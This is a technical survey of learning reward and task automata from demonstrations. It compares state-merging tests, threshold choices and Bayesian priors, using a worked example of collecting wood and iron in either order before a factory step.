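A learner that starts from a prefix tree can accept new orders only by merging states, but the wrong merges make it reward runs that leave steps out. Most methods therefore have a merge threshold, which sets how alike two states must look before the learner merges them. A strict threshold tends to make the automaton reject valid new orders, and a loose one tends to make it reward incomplete runs. With few demonstrations there may be no good threshold, and with a single demonstration there never is.

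### How a merge works

Many tools share one procedure, which von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, describe for AALpy, an open-source Python library for learning automata:

1. Build the prefix tree. Colour its root red, which marks it as a settled state, and colour the root's children blue.
2. For each pair of a red and a blue state, work out what merging them would involve. The merged state has the transitions of both. If both have a transition on the same event, the two states that these transitions lead to must merge as well, and so on down the tree.
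3. Apply the method's test to the merge and everything it implies, and give it a score.
4. If a blue state fails the test with every red state, colour it red. Otherwise, carry out the merge with the best score.
5. Colour the children of red states blue and go back to step 2. Stop when every state is red.

In the seven-state tree for wif and iwf, merging wi with iw forces wif and iwf to merge too, which gives the free-order automaton.

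Merging can also make the automaton reward an incorrect event order. Suppose the learner merges the root with the state w. Both have a transition on i, so the states i and wi must merge too, and f leads from the merged state to acceptance. An agent can then earn the reward by collecting iron and going to the factory, without collecting wood.

*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) defines merging as grouping states. Each group becomes one state that keeps its members' transitions on the same events, redirected to the groups containing their original targets. Under the reject rule, the merged automaton therefore accepts every trace the original did, and possibly more. The learner can repair an automaton that is too narrow, but if a merge makes it too broad, the learner must backtrack to undo the merge.

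### One demonstration is never enough

The prefix tree for the single demonstration wif is a chain of states 0, 1, 2 and 3, with one transition for each event. No matter how the learner groups these states, the merged automaton still has only one transition for each event. The transition on w goes from the group of 0 to the group of 1, the one on i from the group of 1 to the group of 2, and the one on f from the group of 2 to the group of 3, which accepts. Suppose that this automaton also accepts iwf.

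Under the reject rule, the initial state must have a transition on i, so 0 and 1 are in the same group. That transition leads to the group containing 2, which must have a transition on w, so 2 is in the same group as 0. The transition on f therefore starts from the initial state, so the automaton accepts f alone and rewards an agent that walks to the factory carrying nothing.

Under the ignore rule, the automaton accepts a trace with a missing material whether or not 0 and 1 are in the same group. If they are, i leads from the initial state to the group of 2, and f leads from there to acceptance, so the automaton accepts "if", which has no wood. If they are in different groups, the initial state ignores i, so the automaton is still in that state when it reads the rest of the trace, "wf". Since it accepts "iwf", it also accepts "wf", which has no iron.

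Every merge that admits the missing order thus also rewards a run that skips a step. A threshold only selects among merges, so no threshold can recover the free order of w and i from one demonstration. More copies of wif add no states to the tree. If the sample labels f, "if" and wf as failures, the learner must reject every merge that would admit iwf.

Part of this result follows more quickly from counting states. Merging never adds a state, and the free-order automaton has five states while the chain has four.

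### Comparing the next k events

The oldest standard test is k-tails, which Biermann and Feldman published in 1972. *Efficient Induction of Finite State Automata* (2013) defines it as a rule that merges two states if exactly the same event sequences of length up to k can follow them. With a small k, more states look alike, so the learner merges more of them.

For the demonstration wif, the next events from the four states are w, i, f and nothing. All four differ, so for every k of 1 or more, k-tails merges nothing and returns the chain, which accepts only wif. With k = 0, it merges all the states into one that accepts anything, and no value of k gives a result between these two.

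Given the demonstrations wif and iwf, k-tails finds the free-order automaton for any k ≥ 1, because the same event, f, follows both wi and iw. The result is worse when demonstrations continue differently after both materials are collected.

In the earlier example of four interchangeable steps a, b, c and d, with the demonstrations abcd and badc, no value of k gives the right automaton. With k = 1, the states after ab and after bad merge, because only c follows either of them. From the merged state, c can end the task, as it does in badc, so the automaton accepts abc, which omits d. With k = 2, these states stay separate, because cd can follow ab but not bad. Only the two final states merge, and the automaton accepts the two demonstrations but none of the other 22 valid orders.

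Studies of software logs show the same pattern. In an example in *Heuristic-based Mining of Service Behavioral Models from Interaction Traces*, k = 1 merges three pairs of states from two traces. k = 2 merges only one pair, but the model still allows spurious behaviour. *Rigorous Assessment of Model Inference Accuracy using Language Cardinality* (2022) compares k = 2, 4, 6 and 8 on 41 training sets each and confirms that a larger k gives a larger model that generalises less.

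*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) applies k-tails to logs of AI agents working on tasks such as software repair. With k = 1, k-tails produced 1 to 10 times as many states as the paper's own merging method and fitted held-out traces no better. On all but one dataset, no value of k matched that method on both size and fit. The researchers were testing k-tails against their own proposal, but the toy example above shows why a single k may not suit a whole task.

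### Scoring the evidence for a merge

Evidence-driven state merging, or EDSM, ranks the possible merges so that the learner makes the best-supported ones first. Lang, Pearlmutter and Price introduced it in 1998 for samples that contain both accepted and rejected traces. In von Berg and Aichernig's version, a merge's score is the number of states it removes. The threshold is the lowest score the learner accepts.

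For the tree of wif and iwf, the good merge of wi with iw and the bad merge of the root with w each remove two states, so they get the same score. The learner considers the bad merge first because wi and iw are too deep in the tree to be blue at the start. The results below are for a sample that contains only successes.

| Lowest score allowed | Automaton | Runs it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | One state | All runs, including the empty one |
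| 2 | Two states | f alone, or f after any mixture of w and i |
| 3 or more | The seven-state tree | wif and iwf |

The strictest setting does best here only because the sample happens to contain both valid orders. With three or more interchangeable steps and two demonstrations, the tree would miss most of the valid orders.

Failed runs help EDSM more than they help a learner with one demonstration. When the sample includes i then f as a failed run, the learner can't merge the root with w, because f would then lead to both success and failure from the same state. A failed run of w then f blocks merging the root with i for the same reason. In a reinforcement learning loop, the agent supplies such failures whenever it acts on a machine that is too broad.

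*Human in the Loop* (Hammerschmidt, State and Verwer, 2017) shows how much can depend on a few weak merges. The researchers generated 1,000 sequences from a known machine and tried to recover it with a variant of EDSM. The learner made 39 merges, most with scores in the tens or hundreds, but two had a score of 0 because the data neither supported nor contradicted them. The resulting machine was too broad.

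When a user set a minimum score of 10 and continued from the same point, the learner recovered the correct machine. The researchers could recognise a good threshold because they had the original machine to compare with, but someone learning an unknown task would have to spot a wrong merge from their knowledge of the task. Later scores do not reliably reveal the mistake, because the merge right after the first unsupported one scored 1,036, the highest in the run.

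### Comparing frequencies

ALERGIA, which Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994, learns probabilistic automata, and its test compares how often each event follows the two states. Suppose the runs in the sample visit one state n₁ times and another n₂ times, and a given event comes next c₁ and c₂ times. In the form given in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012), the two states are compatible on that event if

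|c₁/n₁ − c₂/n₂| < (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) × √(½ ln(2/α))

The learner checks every possible next event, including the end of the run, and then repeats the check on the states that follow. One failed comparison blocks the merge. The user chooses α between 0 and 1. A smaller α makes the right-hand side larger, so the learner merges more states and returns a smaller automaton.

The left-hand side is a difference between two proportions, so it can't exceed 1. The test therefore can't refuse a merge when the bound is above 1. At α = 0.05, AALpy's default, the bound stays above 1 until the sample visits each state eight times.

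| Visits to each state | Bound at α = 0.05 | Smallest difference that blocks a merge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.21 | None |
| 7 | 1.03 | None |
| 8 | 0.96 | Always in one state, never in the other |
| 30 | 0.50 | About 50 percentage points |
| 185 | 0.20 | About 20 percentage points |

From seven copies of wif, ALERGIA therefore learns a single state that accepts anything, and from eight it learns the fixed-order chain. Neither automaton accepts exactly the right orders, as follows from the proof for a single demonstration.

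The data requirement matters more when the sample contains both orders. Five demonstrations of wif and five of iwf visit the root ten times and every other state five times. With these counts, all the bounds are above 1, so ALERGIA merges everything into one state. With eight demonstrations of each order, it rejects the bad merges and returns the free-order automaton. k-tails needs only one demonstration of each because it treats any difference in the observed futures as real.

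A larger α reduces the number of visits required to distinguish two states. At α = 0.2, five demonstrations of each order are enough. But even at α = 1, the largest possible value, the bound for two states with one visit each is 1.18, so ALERGIA can never distinguish them.

*Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* describes a way to choose α from the data. The researchers run the learner with several values of α and keep the automaton A with the highest Bayesian information criterion, log P(S) − ½ |A| log N, where P(S) is the probability that A assigns to the sample, |A| is its size and N is the amount of data.

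For the ten demonstrations above, the one-state automaton gives each event, and the end of the run, a probability of ¼, so log P(S) is −55.5. The free-order automaton gives w and i a probability of ½ each as the first event and every later step a probability of 1, so log P(S) is −6.9. The penalty for its extra states is much smaller than this difference, so the criterion picks the free-order automaton. If all ten demonstrations were wif, the chain would give them a probability of 1, and the criterion would pick the chain.

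The statistical guarantee for such tests also covers only one of the two errors. *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (2026) analyses a similar test for probabilistic automata. If the sampled runs are independent, the test keeps the chance of refusing to merge two equivalent states below 2α, but the chance of wrongly merging two different states depends on the sample size. With only a handful of demonstrations, setting α = 0.05 therefore protects only against leaving the automaton too narrow, and the learner may still merge states that differ.

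Von Berg and Aichernig tested several learners on 200 traces from a simulated car alarm that sometimes fails to register a closing door. ALERGIA's automaton was off by one state because it had merged too aggressively, which they call a known problem when data are scarce. When they added a rule against merging states with different lock or door positions, the learner made only one mistake. The equivalent rule for the bridge would forbid merging states in which the agent holds different materials. It would prevent all the bad merges in this section, but an automaton learned from a single demonstration would still be a chain.

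With large samples, the test tends instead to keep apart states that could be merged. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, ALERGIA found 8 to 12 states on datasets of up to 500 traces, as many as the paper's own method. On larger datasets it found 35 states for one set of logs and 24 for another, 1.4 and 3.4 times as many as the paper's method. The paper attributes this to the test, which, given more data, separates states that allow the same next steps but differ in how often each one occurs. Habits can therefore keep states apart when the traces are demonstrations. If people usually do c after ab but d after ba, a large sample will stop ALERGIA from merging the two states, even if both steps are valid after either.

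*FlexFringe* (2022), a paper on a configurable state-merging tool, describes another way ALERGIA can keep too many states. One merge may combine many pairs of states, and ALERGIA tests each pair separately, so a single failed test is enough to block a correct merge. A likelihood-ratio test instead evaluates the whole merge at once, checking whether the drop in likelihood is small compared with the number of parameters saved.

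### Forbidding sequences that never occurred

*DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) compared state merging with another approach on reinforcement learning data. Its agent explores a game, records which objects it touches, and learns an automaton from these traces. The agent receives a bonus for touching objects that are new in the current episode, and it trains a separate neural network for each automaton state.

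The DeepSynth paper also applied MINT, a tool that implements several kinds of state merging, to the traces from seven Minecraft-like crafting tasks, using various settings. The resulting automata were either very large or too broad, in extreme cases with a single state. The smallest automaton that best fitted the traces had 49 states for one task and 14 for another, while DeepSynth's had 6 and 5.

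This example shows that the threshold can be hard to set, but it is weaker evidence about event orders missing from training. Hasanbeig and colleagues don't report how either kind of automaton handles new traces. The training traces come from exploration rather than successful runs, so a 49-state automaton may be cumbersome without rejecting any valid way to finish the task. In DeepSynth, the environment also gives the reward for completing the task, so a poor automaton may slow the agent down without preventing it from getting that reward.

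DeepSynth's algorithm comes from work on hardware and software logs. Jeppu, Melham and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Concise Models from Long Execution Traces*, search for an automaton as follows:

1. Cut the trace into overlapping windows of three events and discard duplicates.
2. Starting with one state, look for an automaton that contains every window and has at most one transition per event from each state.
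3. List all the sequences of l consecutive transitions in this automaton. If any of them never occurs in the trace, forbid it and search again.
4. If no automaton of this size is left, add a state and repeat.

The length l acts as the merge threshold. A higher l copies the trace more exactly but makes the search longer. Both papers use l = 2, which they describe as a workable balance between search time and over-generalisation.

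For the bridge, the table gives the smallest automaton that accepts the demonstrations from its initial state and contains no forbidden sequence, if the state at the end of a demonstration is the accepting one.

| Demonstrations | l | States | Runs it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| wif | 1 | 1 | All sequences of w, i and f |
| wif | 2 | 4 | wif |
| wif, iwf | 2 | 4 | wif and iwf, but also wf and "if" |
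| wif, iwf | 3 | 5 | wif and iwf |

With l = 2, the automaton can be too strict or too loose, depending on which orders the learner has seen. If the learner has seen only wif, it forbids the pair iw, because iron never came directly before wood, and so excludes the valid order iwf. If the learner has seen both orders, it allows the pair wf, which occurs in iwf, and the automaton rewards an agent that skips the iron. Setting l = 3 fixes this example because the whole task is three events long.

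Jeppu and colleagues also compared their algorithm with MINT on six system traces. MINT's automaton had 91 states and theirs had 7 on a log of a USB device being attached, and the counts were 377 and 4 on a simple counter. MINT was much faster when it finished, taking 35 seconds on the USB log while their algorithm took about an hour, but it produced no model for the two traces with more than 20,000 events. These results show that the algorithm yields compact automata, but they provide little evidence about order freedom, because a system log records what a program did and does not contain alternative ways to complete a task.

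### A merge test without a threshold

The learner in PROVIA, the detector of mistakes in videos of cooking and assembly, has no similarity threshold. For each state, Wen and colleagues count how often the demonstrations stopped there and how often each next step followed. They then compare two explanations of the counts for a pair of states, one in which both states share the same probabilities and one in which each has its own. The learner merges the pair if the shared explanation makes the data more probable:

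log E(n₁ + n₂) − log E(n₁) − log E(n₂) > 0

Here n₁ and n₂ are the counts for the two states, and E(n) is the probability of the counts n, averaged over all the outcome probabilities a state could have. The average uses the Jeffreys prior, which amounts to starting the count for each possible outcome at one half.

Suppose the sample visits each of two states once, the run continues both times, and there are three possible next steps. The evidence has one part for whether the run continues or stops and another for which step comes next.

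- **Continuing or stopping.** A single state that continued once has probability 1/2. A shared state that continued twice has probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The ratio is (3/8) / (1/2 × 1/2) = 1.5.
- **Next step, if the two agree.** Each state on its own has probability 1/3. A shared state has probability 1/3 × 3/5 = 1/5. The ratio is (1/5) / (1/9) = 1.8.
- **Next step, if they differ.** The shared probability is 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15, and the ratio is (1/15) / (1/9) = 0.6.

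If the next steps agree, the total ratio is 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7, so the learner merges the states. If they differ, the ratio is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so it keeps them separate. Two visits are enough for a sensible decision, whereas ALERGIA at its default setting would merge the states in both cases.

The prior still acts partly as a threshold. With K possible next steps, the ratio for two states that disagree is 1.5 × K/(K + 2). It reaches 1 at K = 4 and is 1.36 at K = 20, which favours merging two states whose only similarity is that neither run stopped there. Wen and colleagues avoid such merges by considering only pairs of states that share an observed next step.

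PROVIA also never merges a state with its own ancestor in the tree, so that repeated steps and flexible orders remain distinguishable. This ban rules out the bad merges from the proof above, because the states of a single demonstration are all ancestors or descendants of one another. Given only wif, PROVIA therefore keeps the chain. Given wif and iwf, the ban allows only one pair with a shared next step, wi and iw, and PROVIA merges them because they pass the test. It accepts both orders if both were demonstrated, and otherwise only the one that was.

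Its automata from real recordings were nearly linear. After merging, a state allowed 1.01 to 1.18 next steps on average, and the prefix trees had shrunk by only 1% to 14%. There were few recordings for tasks of this length. CaptainCook4D, a set of cooking videos, had an average of 3.9 correct recordings per recipe and about 28 steps per recording.

PROVIA softens the consequences by giving unseen steps a small probability, which is 10% with four demonstrations. Suppose all four were wif and a person now works in the order iwf. The first step, i, is unseen from the initial state, so the automaton stays there. Step w then moves it to a state from which only i was seen, so f is also unseen. Ignoring an allowance for steps that the video model misses, the probability of this valid order is multiplied by 10% twice, and the video evidence has to make up for a factor of about 100.

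Wen and colleagues measured false alarms directly, since an assistant that interrupts people too often is of little use. They set each method's alarm threshold on validation recordings to allow at most one false alarm per ten minutes of correct work, then measured how many mistakes each method caught on test recordings.

| Benchmark | Mistakes PROVIA caught | Best other trained method | PROVIA's false alarms per minute |
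|---|---|---|---|
| CaptainCook4D (cooking) | 15.4% | 12.8% | 0.075 |
| HoloAssist (mixed tasks) | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.093 |
| IndustReal (assembly) | 9.8% | 25.5% | 0.126 |

On IndustReal, a control that used only elapsed time, with no video, caught 29.4% of the mistakes at this setting. That test set has only 17 mistakes, so the figures are unstable. On the other two benchmarks, PROVIA caught more mistakes than competing methods without exceeding the allowance, but still missed most of them.

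Wen and colleagues don't break down the false alarms by cause, so it is unclear how many came from valid orders missing from the automaton. Another of their tests suggests that the automaton had little influence. They replaced PROVIA's estimate of the current automaton state with a uniform guess and measured average precision, a score for how well a detector ranks mistakes above correct steps. It fell from 0.131 to 0.127 on HoloAssist and from 0.153 to 0.147 on IndustReal, and rose from 0.364 to 0.371 on CaptainCook4D. PROVIA also keeps a separate learned record of the steps the person has performed, and its accuracy fell more when the researchers erased that record.

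## How do priors decide between a fixed order and a free one?

A merge threshold applies the same test to every pair of states, whatever the task. A learner can instead use a prior, which ranks whole automata before training, and return the highest-ranked one that fits the data. The prior matters most when the demonstrations fit both a fixed-order automaton and a free-order one. Many learners rank the automaton with the fewest states highest. Bayesian learners, which give each candidate a probability and update it with every trace, tend to select the narrowest candidate that covers the demonstrations. Neither method reliably selects the free order after a handful of identical runs.

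### The smallest automaton that fits

Exact learners use a solver to find an automaton that fits every trace with as few states as possible. If no automaton with n states fits, the learner tries n + 1. JIRP can use a SAT solver, while *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* uses ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples.

Suppose the run wif has earned the reward and the runs f, wf and "if" have not. The reward came with the factory, so the unfinished runs w and wi earned nothing either. The automaton ignores unlisted events.

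Three states are too few. One would be the initial state and one the accepting state, leaving one in the middle. The run f earned nothing, so the transition on f into the accepting state must start from the middle state. The run wf also earned nothing, so after w the automaton cannot be in the middle state and must still be in the initial state. Then i must take it to the middle state. But then the run "if" would earn the reward too.

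Four states are enough, and as in the JIRP example, the fixed-order chain ties with the automaton that accepts the factory after any two pickups. The second automaton correctly rewards iwf but wrongly rewards wwf. The correct automaton has five states, so a learner that minimises states cannot return it yet.

If the learner breaks the tie by counting transitions, it picks the chain, which has three transitions to the other automaton's five. That result depends on the notation, because ISA allows negated conditions on transitions, and a single transition on "anything except the factory" covers both pickups. If the learner also deletes steps without events, the two automata have the same number of transitions as well.

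Two more traces force the fifth state:

| Evidence so far | Smallest automaton that fits |
|---|---|
| wif rewarded; f, wf and "if" not | Four states, either the fixed order or any two pickups |
| The same, and iwf rewarded | Four states, any two pickups |
| The same, and wwf not rewarded | Five states, the free order |

The trace iwf rules out the chain and requires that w and i each take the automaton out of the initial state. If both led to the same state, a second w would count as much as an i, and the automaton would reward wwf. The automaton therefore needs separate states for "wood" and "iron". Among the five-state automata that fit, the free-order one has the fewest transitions. If wwf arrives before iwf, the learner chooses the chain until iwf arrives.

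Successful runs alone would never force the fifth state, because the two-pickup automaton accepts every run that builds an iron bridge.

### Smallest in which language?

Which hypothesis is smallest depends on how the learner writes hypotheses down. Some learners look for formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "next" and "eventually" for conditions on a sequence. The table counts each event and operator as one symbol, as in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026). The fixed order reads "eventually wood, then eventually iron, then eventually the factory". The free order reads "eventually wood and later the factory, and eventually iron and later the factory". These formulas state the conditions directly, and shorter ones may exist.

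| Free steps before the factory | States, fixed order | States, free order | Symbols, fixed order | Symbols, free order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| 5 | 7 | 33 | 17 | 29 |

With five free steps, the free-order automaton is almost five times as large as the chain, but its formula is less than twice as long as the chain's. A preference for short formulas therefore penalises free orders much less than a preference for small automata does.

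It can also lead to odd results. For the first four runs above, "next, next, factory" fits with only three symbols. It means that the third event is the factory, which fits because every unrewarded run has fewer than three events. It accepts iwf, but also wwf and iif.

Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, look for the shortest formula because people find it easier to interpret, even if a longer one would fit the data better. This is a good reason to want short formulas, but it has little to do with which tasks people set. They also let the user choose what fraction of the traces the formula may misclassify. Like the penalties in Prob-IRM, this tolerance can lead the learner to ignore a rare valid order. If one of 50 labelled runs is a success in the order iwf and the tolerance is 5%, the learner does not have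 to lengthen its formula to accept that run.

### Why repeated demonstrations favour the fixed order

A Bayesian learner's preference for narrow hypotheses comes from the data. If a demonstrator picks at random among the valid orders, each order is more probable when the task has fewer of them. Repeated demonstrations of one order are therefore more likely if the task allows only that order. This idea is called the size principle, and Shah and colleagues, discussed below, trace it to Joshua Tenenbaum's research on concept learning.

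For the iron bridge, suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.8 that wood and iron can come in either order, and 0.1 for each of the two fixed orders. A demonstration is wif half the time if the order is free, and every time if wood must come first.

- After one demonstration of wif, the free order has weight 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4 and the wood-first order has 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The iron-first order drops out. The probability of the free order is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, as before.
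- After three, the weights are 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1 and 0.1, so the probability is 0.5.
- After five, they are 0.8 × 1/32 = 0.025 and 0.1, so it is 0.2.

The first demonstration doesn't change the probability of the free order, because it shows which fixed order is still possible but not whether the order is fixed. Each later repetition halves the odds of the free order. A single demonstration of iwf would rule out both fixed orders.

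When there are more free steps, a repeated order is much stronger evidence that the order is fixed. Suppose the prior gives probability 0.8 to five steps being free and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over their 120 possible fixed orders. One demonstration again leaves the probability of a free order at 0.8, but a second identical one lowers it to about 0.03, because a demonstrator choosing at random would repeat the first order only once in 120 times.

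A habitual demonstrator would repeat the same order far more often. Suppose the learner knows that, when wood and iron can be collected in either order, the demonstrator follows a usual order 90% of the time, but doesn't know which order that is. If the order is free, the probability of m identical demonstrations of wif is then (0.9^m + 0.1^m)/2. The table gives the resulting probability that the order is free.

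| Identical demonstrations | Demonstrator picks at random | Follows a habit 90% of the time | Always follows a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 20 | below 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

If the demonstrator always follows a habit, further repetitions provide no evidence about whether the order is required. A learner that wrongly assumes random choice would be almost certain after ten demonstrations that wood must come first. The calculation is correct in every column, so the error comes only from the assumption about how people choose. Estimates for one pair of steps at a time, as in *TaPeR* (2026), rely on a similar assumption when they treat both orders of an unconstrained pair as equally likely.

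### A prior over ways to set a table

The best-known early application of the size principle to task orders is by Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. Their hypotheses are temporal-logic formulas with three parts: conditions that must always hold, steps the agent must complete, and pairs of steps that must happen in a given order. They propose three priors for the order part:

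1. **Linear chain.** All steps follow one sequence, and every sequence is equally likely.
2. **Sets of chains.** The program shuffles the steps and cuts the result into chains, with a 30% chance of a cut after each step. Steps in different chains are free.
3. **Forest.** Each step may have several follow-up steps, which are free among themselves. The program adds steps one at a time, either at the top level or below an existing step.

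The first prior gives every free order a probability of zero, so no amount of data can lead the learner to one.

The other two priors also exclude the iron bridge, because its factory step must wait for both wood and iron, which can come in either order. In a chain or a forest, all the steps before a given step are themselves in a fixed order. A learner that has seen both wif and iwf can therefore keep w ≺ f or i ≺ f, but not both. If it keeps w ≺ f, it accepts wfi, in which the agent uses the factory before it has iron. None of the tasks that Shah and colleagues tested had a step that must wait for two unordered steps.

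Their main likelihood function doubles the probability of a compliant demonstration for every clause in the formula. This makes sense for one pair of free steps, because fixing their order excludes half the possibilities. But the formula has a clause for every ordered pair, so a chain of five steps has ten clauses and gains a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 from each demonstration. If the order were chosen at random, the factor would be 120, because the chain allows only one of the 120 possible orders. For eight steps, the two factors are about 268 million and 40,320. The function therefore favours long chains even more strongly than the size principle does.

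Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that treats every formula that a demonstration satisfies as equally good. In a simulated task of visiting four points in a fixed order, this likelihood favoured simple, uninformative formulas.

In a second simulation, the agent had to visit points 1, 3 and 5 in that order and could visit points 2 and 4 at any time. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable candidates under both the sets-of-chains and forest priors. The simulated agent followed the true specification, so this test did not cover people's habits.

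The third test used 71 recordings of people setting a table with up to eight pieces. The only real order constraint was that the dinner plate, small plate and bowl go down in that order when they are stacked. With the sets-of-chains prior, the model found the true specification in all cases. With the forest prior and all 71 recordings, it also required the fork to go down before the spoon, a constraint that four of the recordings violated.

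Every recording showed an acceptable way to set the table, so the four exceptions should have ruled out the constraint. The model probably kept the constraint because it tolerates exceptions in case some demonstrations are faulty, and Shah and colleagues set the penalty so that one violation cancels about four compliant demonstrations. Some of the other 67 recordings may not have been evidence for the constraint, because it holds automatically if the table has no fork or no spoon, and the likelihood counts such a recording as compliant.

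Overall, the inferred and true specifications were still over 90% similar, measured as the number of clauses they share divided by the number that appear in either. This measure counts a spurious order as one wrong clause among many, although that clause rules out one of the two acceptable orders for a pair of events.

Follow-up work kept the model and added other data. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) uses the same approach to infer specifications from a teacher's demonstrations, and *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) adds a label for whether each execution was acceptable. Labeling a run with the spoon first as "acceptable" would count against the fork constraint, but only if someone produces such a run.

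### Comparing the demonstrator with random actions

Shah and colleagues' likelihood does not depend on the map. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2018), presented at the same conference, uses one that does. It applies the principle of maximum entropy, assuming nothing about the demonstrator's behaviour except how often it satisfies the task. For a candidate specification, let q be the demonstrator's success rate and r the success rate of an agent that acts at random. The probability of a successful demonstration is its probability under random actions multiplied by q/r. For a failed one, the multiplier is (1 − q)/(1 − r).

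If all m demonstrations satisfy the specification, q is 1 and the multiplier is (1/r)^m. Each successful demonstration therefore gives a large boost to a specification that random actions rarely satisfy. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if specifications are nested, so that each accepts everything the previous one does, and all accept the same demonstrations, the narrowest is the most probable. Their prior is uniform over the candidates, except that it excludes any specification that random actions satisfy more often than the demonstrator does.

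For the iron bridge, the strength of the evidence therefore depends on how likely iwf is on the map. Suppose random actions produce wif in 1% of runs. The table combines their likelihood with the earlier prior of 0.8 for the free order.

| Random runs that complete iwf | Advantage of the chain per demonstration of wif | Probability of the free order after five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 0.83 |
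| None | 1 | 0.89 |

If the map makes iwf impossible, as on the training line with the wood in front of the iron, repeated demonstrations of wif are no evidence that the task requires wood first. This improves on counting orders, but the method still treats the demonstrator as choosing among successful runs with the same relative probabilities as a random agent. Someone who always takes the shortest route may collect wood first every time on a map where random actions produce iwf just as often, and the method would take this as evidence that the task requires wood first.

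With the uniform prior that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use, the chain wins in the first two rows, although only slightly in the second. Their theorem also implies that if the pool contained the specification "exactly the demonstrated runs", which is equivalent to the unmerged prefix tree, the learner would always choose it, because no other specification that covers all the demonstrations can be narrower. The learner generalises only because the pool leaves such specifications out.

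The experiment used a pool of 930 formulas, which a short grammar generated from four tile colours. The robot already knew that it had to reach a charging tile and avoid lava. Five demonstrations showed an additional rule, that a robot that has stepped in water must dry off before it recharges. The method found exactly this rule in about 95 seconds. It had to compute the random success rate for only 172 candidates, because it could skip those that were broader than another candidate covering the same demonstrations. Preferring narrower specifications can therefore help a learner find a real ordering constraint, since a learner that preferred the broadest specification would have missed this one.

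### What has changed since 2025

Newer methods have started to replace the assumption of random choice with data or knowledge from outside the demonstrations. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) first finds constraints that every demonstration satisfies. It then estimates whether the demonstrator intended each one, using a second set of demonstrations that people or programs produced without the specification. A constraint that often holds in the second set too was probably not intended.

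The method concerns where people put objects, but the idea also applies to order. If people who have no instructions about order collect wood first in half of their runs, five demonstrations of wif in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If they collect wood first in 90% of their runs, this would happen 59% of the time, and the five demonstrations would be weak evidence about the task. It is hard to obtain comparison runs that share the demonstrators' habits and layout but not the constraint.

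*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) learns a probabilistic automaton whose probabilities represent the demonstrator's preferences. The user also supplies a formula for what must never happen. One such formula can exclude infinitely many bad runs, so demonstrations are no longer the only way to exclude them. In the bridge task, a formula that forbids using the factory before collecting both materials would make it safe to merge states much more freely.

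Roy and Huang's learner asks a teacher instead. It starts with the smallest formula that fits a few labelled traces and keeps a list of all the other formulas that fit, up to a size limit. Then it repeats three steps:

1. It picks a rival from the list and searches for a trace that one of the two formulas accepts and the other rejects.
2. If it finds one, it asks the teacher whether the trace is acceptable. Otherwise, the formulas are equivalent and it discards the rival.
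3. It deletes every formula that disagrees with the answer. If this includes the current formula, the rival takes its place.

For the tied four-state automata, asking about iwf and wwf would be enough to rule out both.

In tests on 36 target formulas, with a program playing the teacher, the learner found every target when it compared its formula with all its rivals. Beyond the ten initial traces, it needed 6.2 answers on average when it could ask about any trace, and 2.5 when it could ask only about runs possible in a simulated environment. The list held up to 5.1 million formulas. However, the learner knew the target's size to within one symbol, and no target had more than seven symbols, while the direct formula for the free-order bridge has 11.

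The teacher can also give hints, such as saying that events happen in the wrong order. The learner can use a hint to rank formulas or to remove some from the search. A wrong ranking leads to extra questions, but a wrong removal can leave the learner with the wrong formula. The same distinction applies to Shah and colleagues' priors, because more data can overcome a low prior probability but not a probability of zero.

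Finally, Roy and Huang test the result on new labelled traces. If 60 random traces all agree with the formula, its error rate is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to traces like those in the test. If the test traces come from a demonstrator who nearly always collects wood first, a formula that rejects iwf will probably pass.

### Weighing the two errors

A probability does not determine whether the learner should keep a constraint, because the two possible mistakes rarely cost the same. Let p be the probability that the task really requires wood before iron, C_drop the cost of wrongly dropping the constraint, and C_keep the cost of wrongly keeping it. The learner should keep the constraint if

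p × C_drop > (1 − p) × C_keep,

which is the same as p > C_keep/(C_keep + C_drop). A learner that chooses the more probable of two automata uses a cut-off of one half, as if both mistakes cost the same.

Suppose five demonstrations show the same order and the demonstrator follows habits 90% of the time. The earlier table gives a probability of 0.7 that the order is free, so p = 0.3. The costs below are invented for illustration.

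In the earlier grid example, the bridge took 14 steps with iron first and 30 with wood first. If an agent builds 1,000 bridges and the constraint is false, keeping it wastes 16,000 steps. If the constraint is real and the learner drops it, the agent tries iwf and fails. Ten failures before someone notices would waste 140 steps. Keeping the constraint therefore wastes an expected 0.7 × 16,000 = 11,200 steps, and dropping it wastes an expected 0.3 × 140 = 42. The learner should drop the constraint unless p, the probability that it is real, is above 99%.

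The result depends on someone checking whether there is a bridge. Doubtful constraints are worth dropping when failures are cheap and visible.

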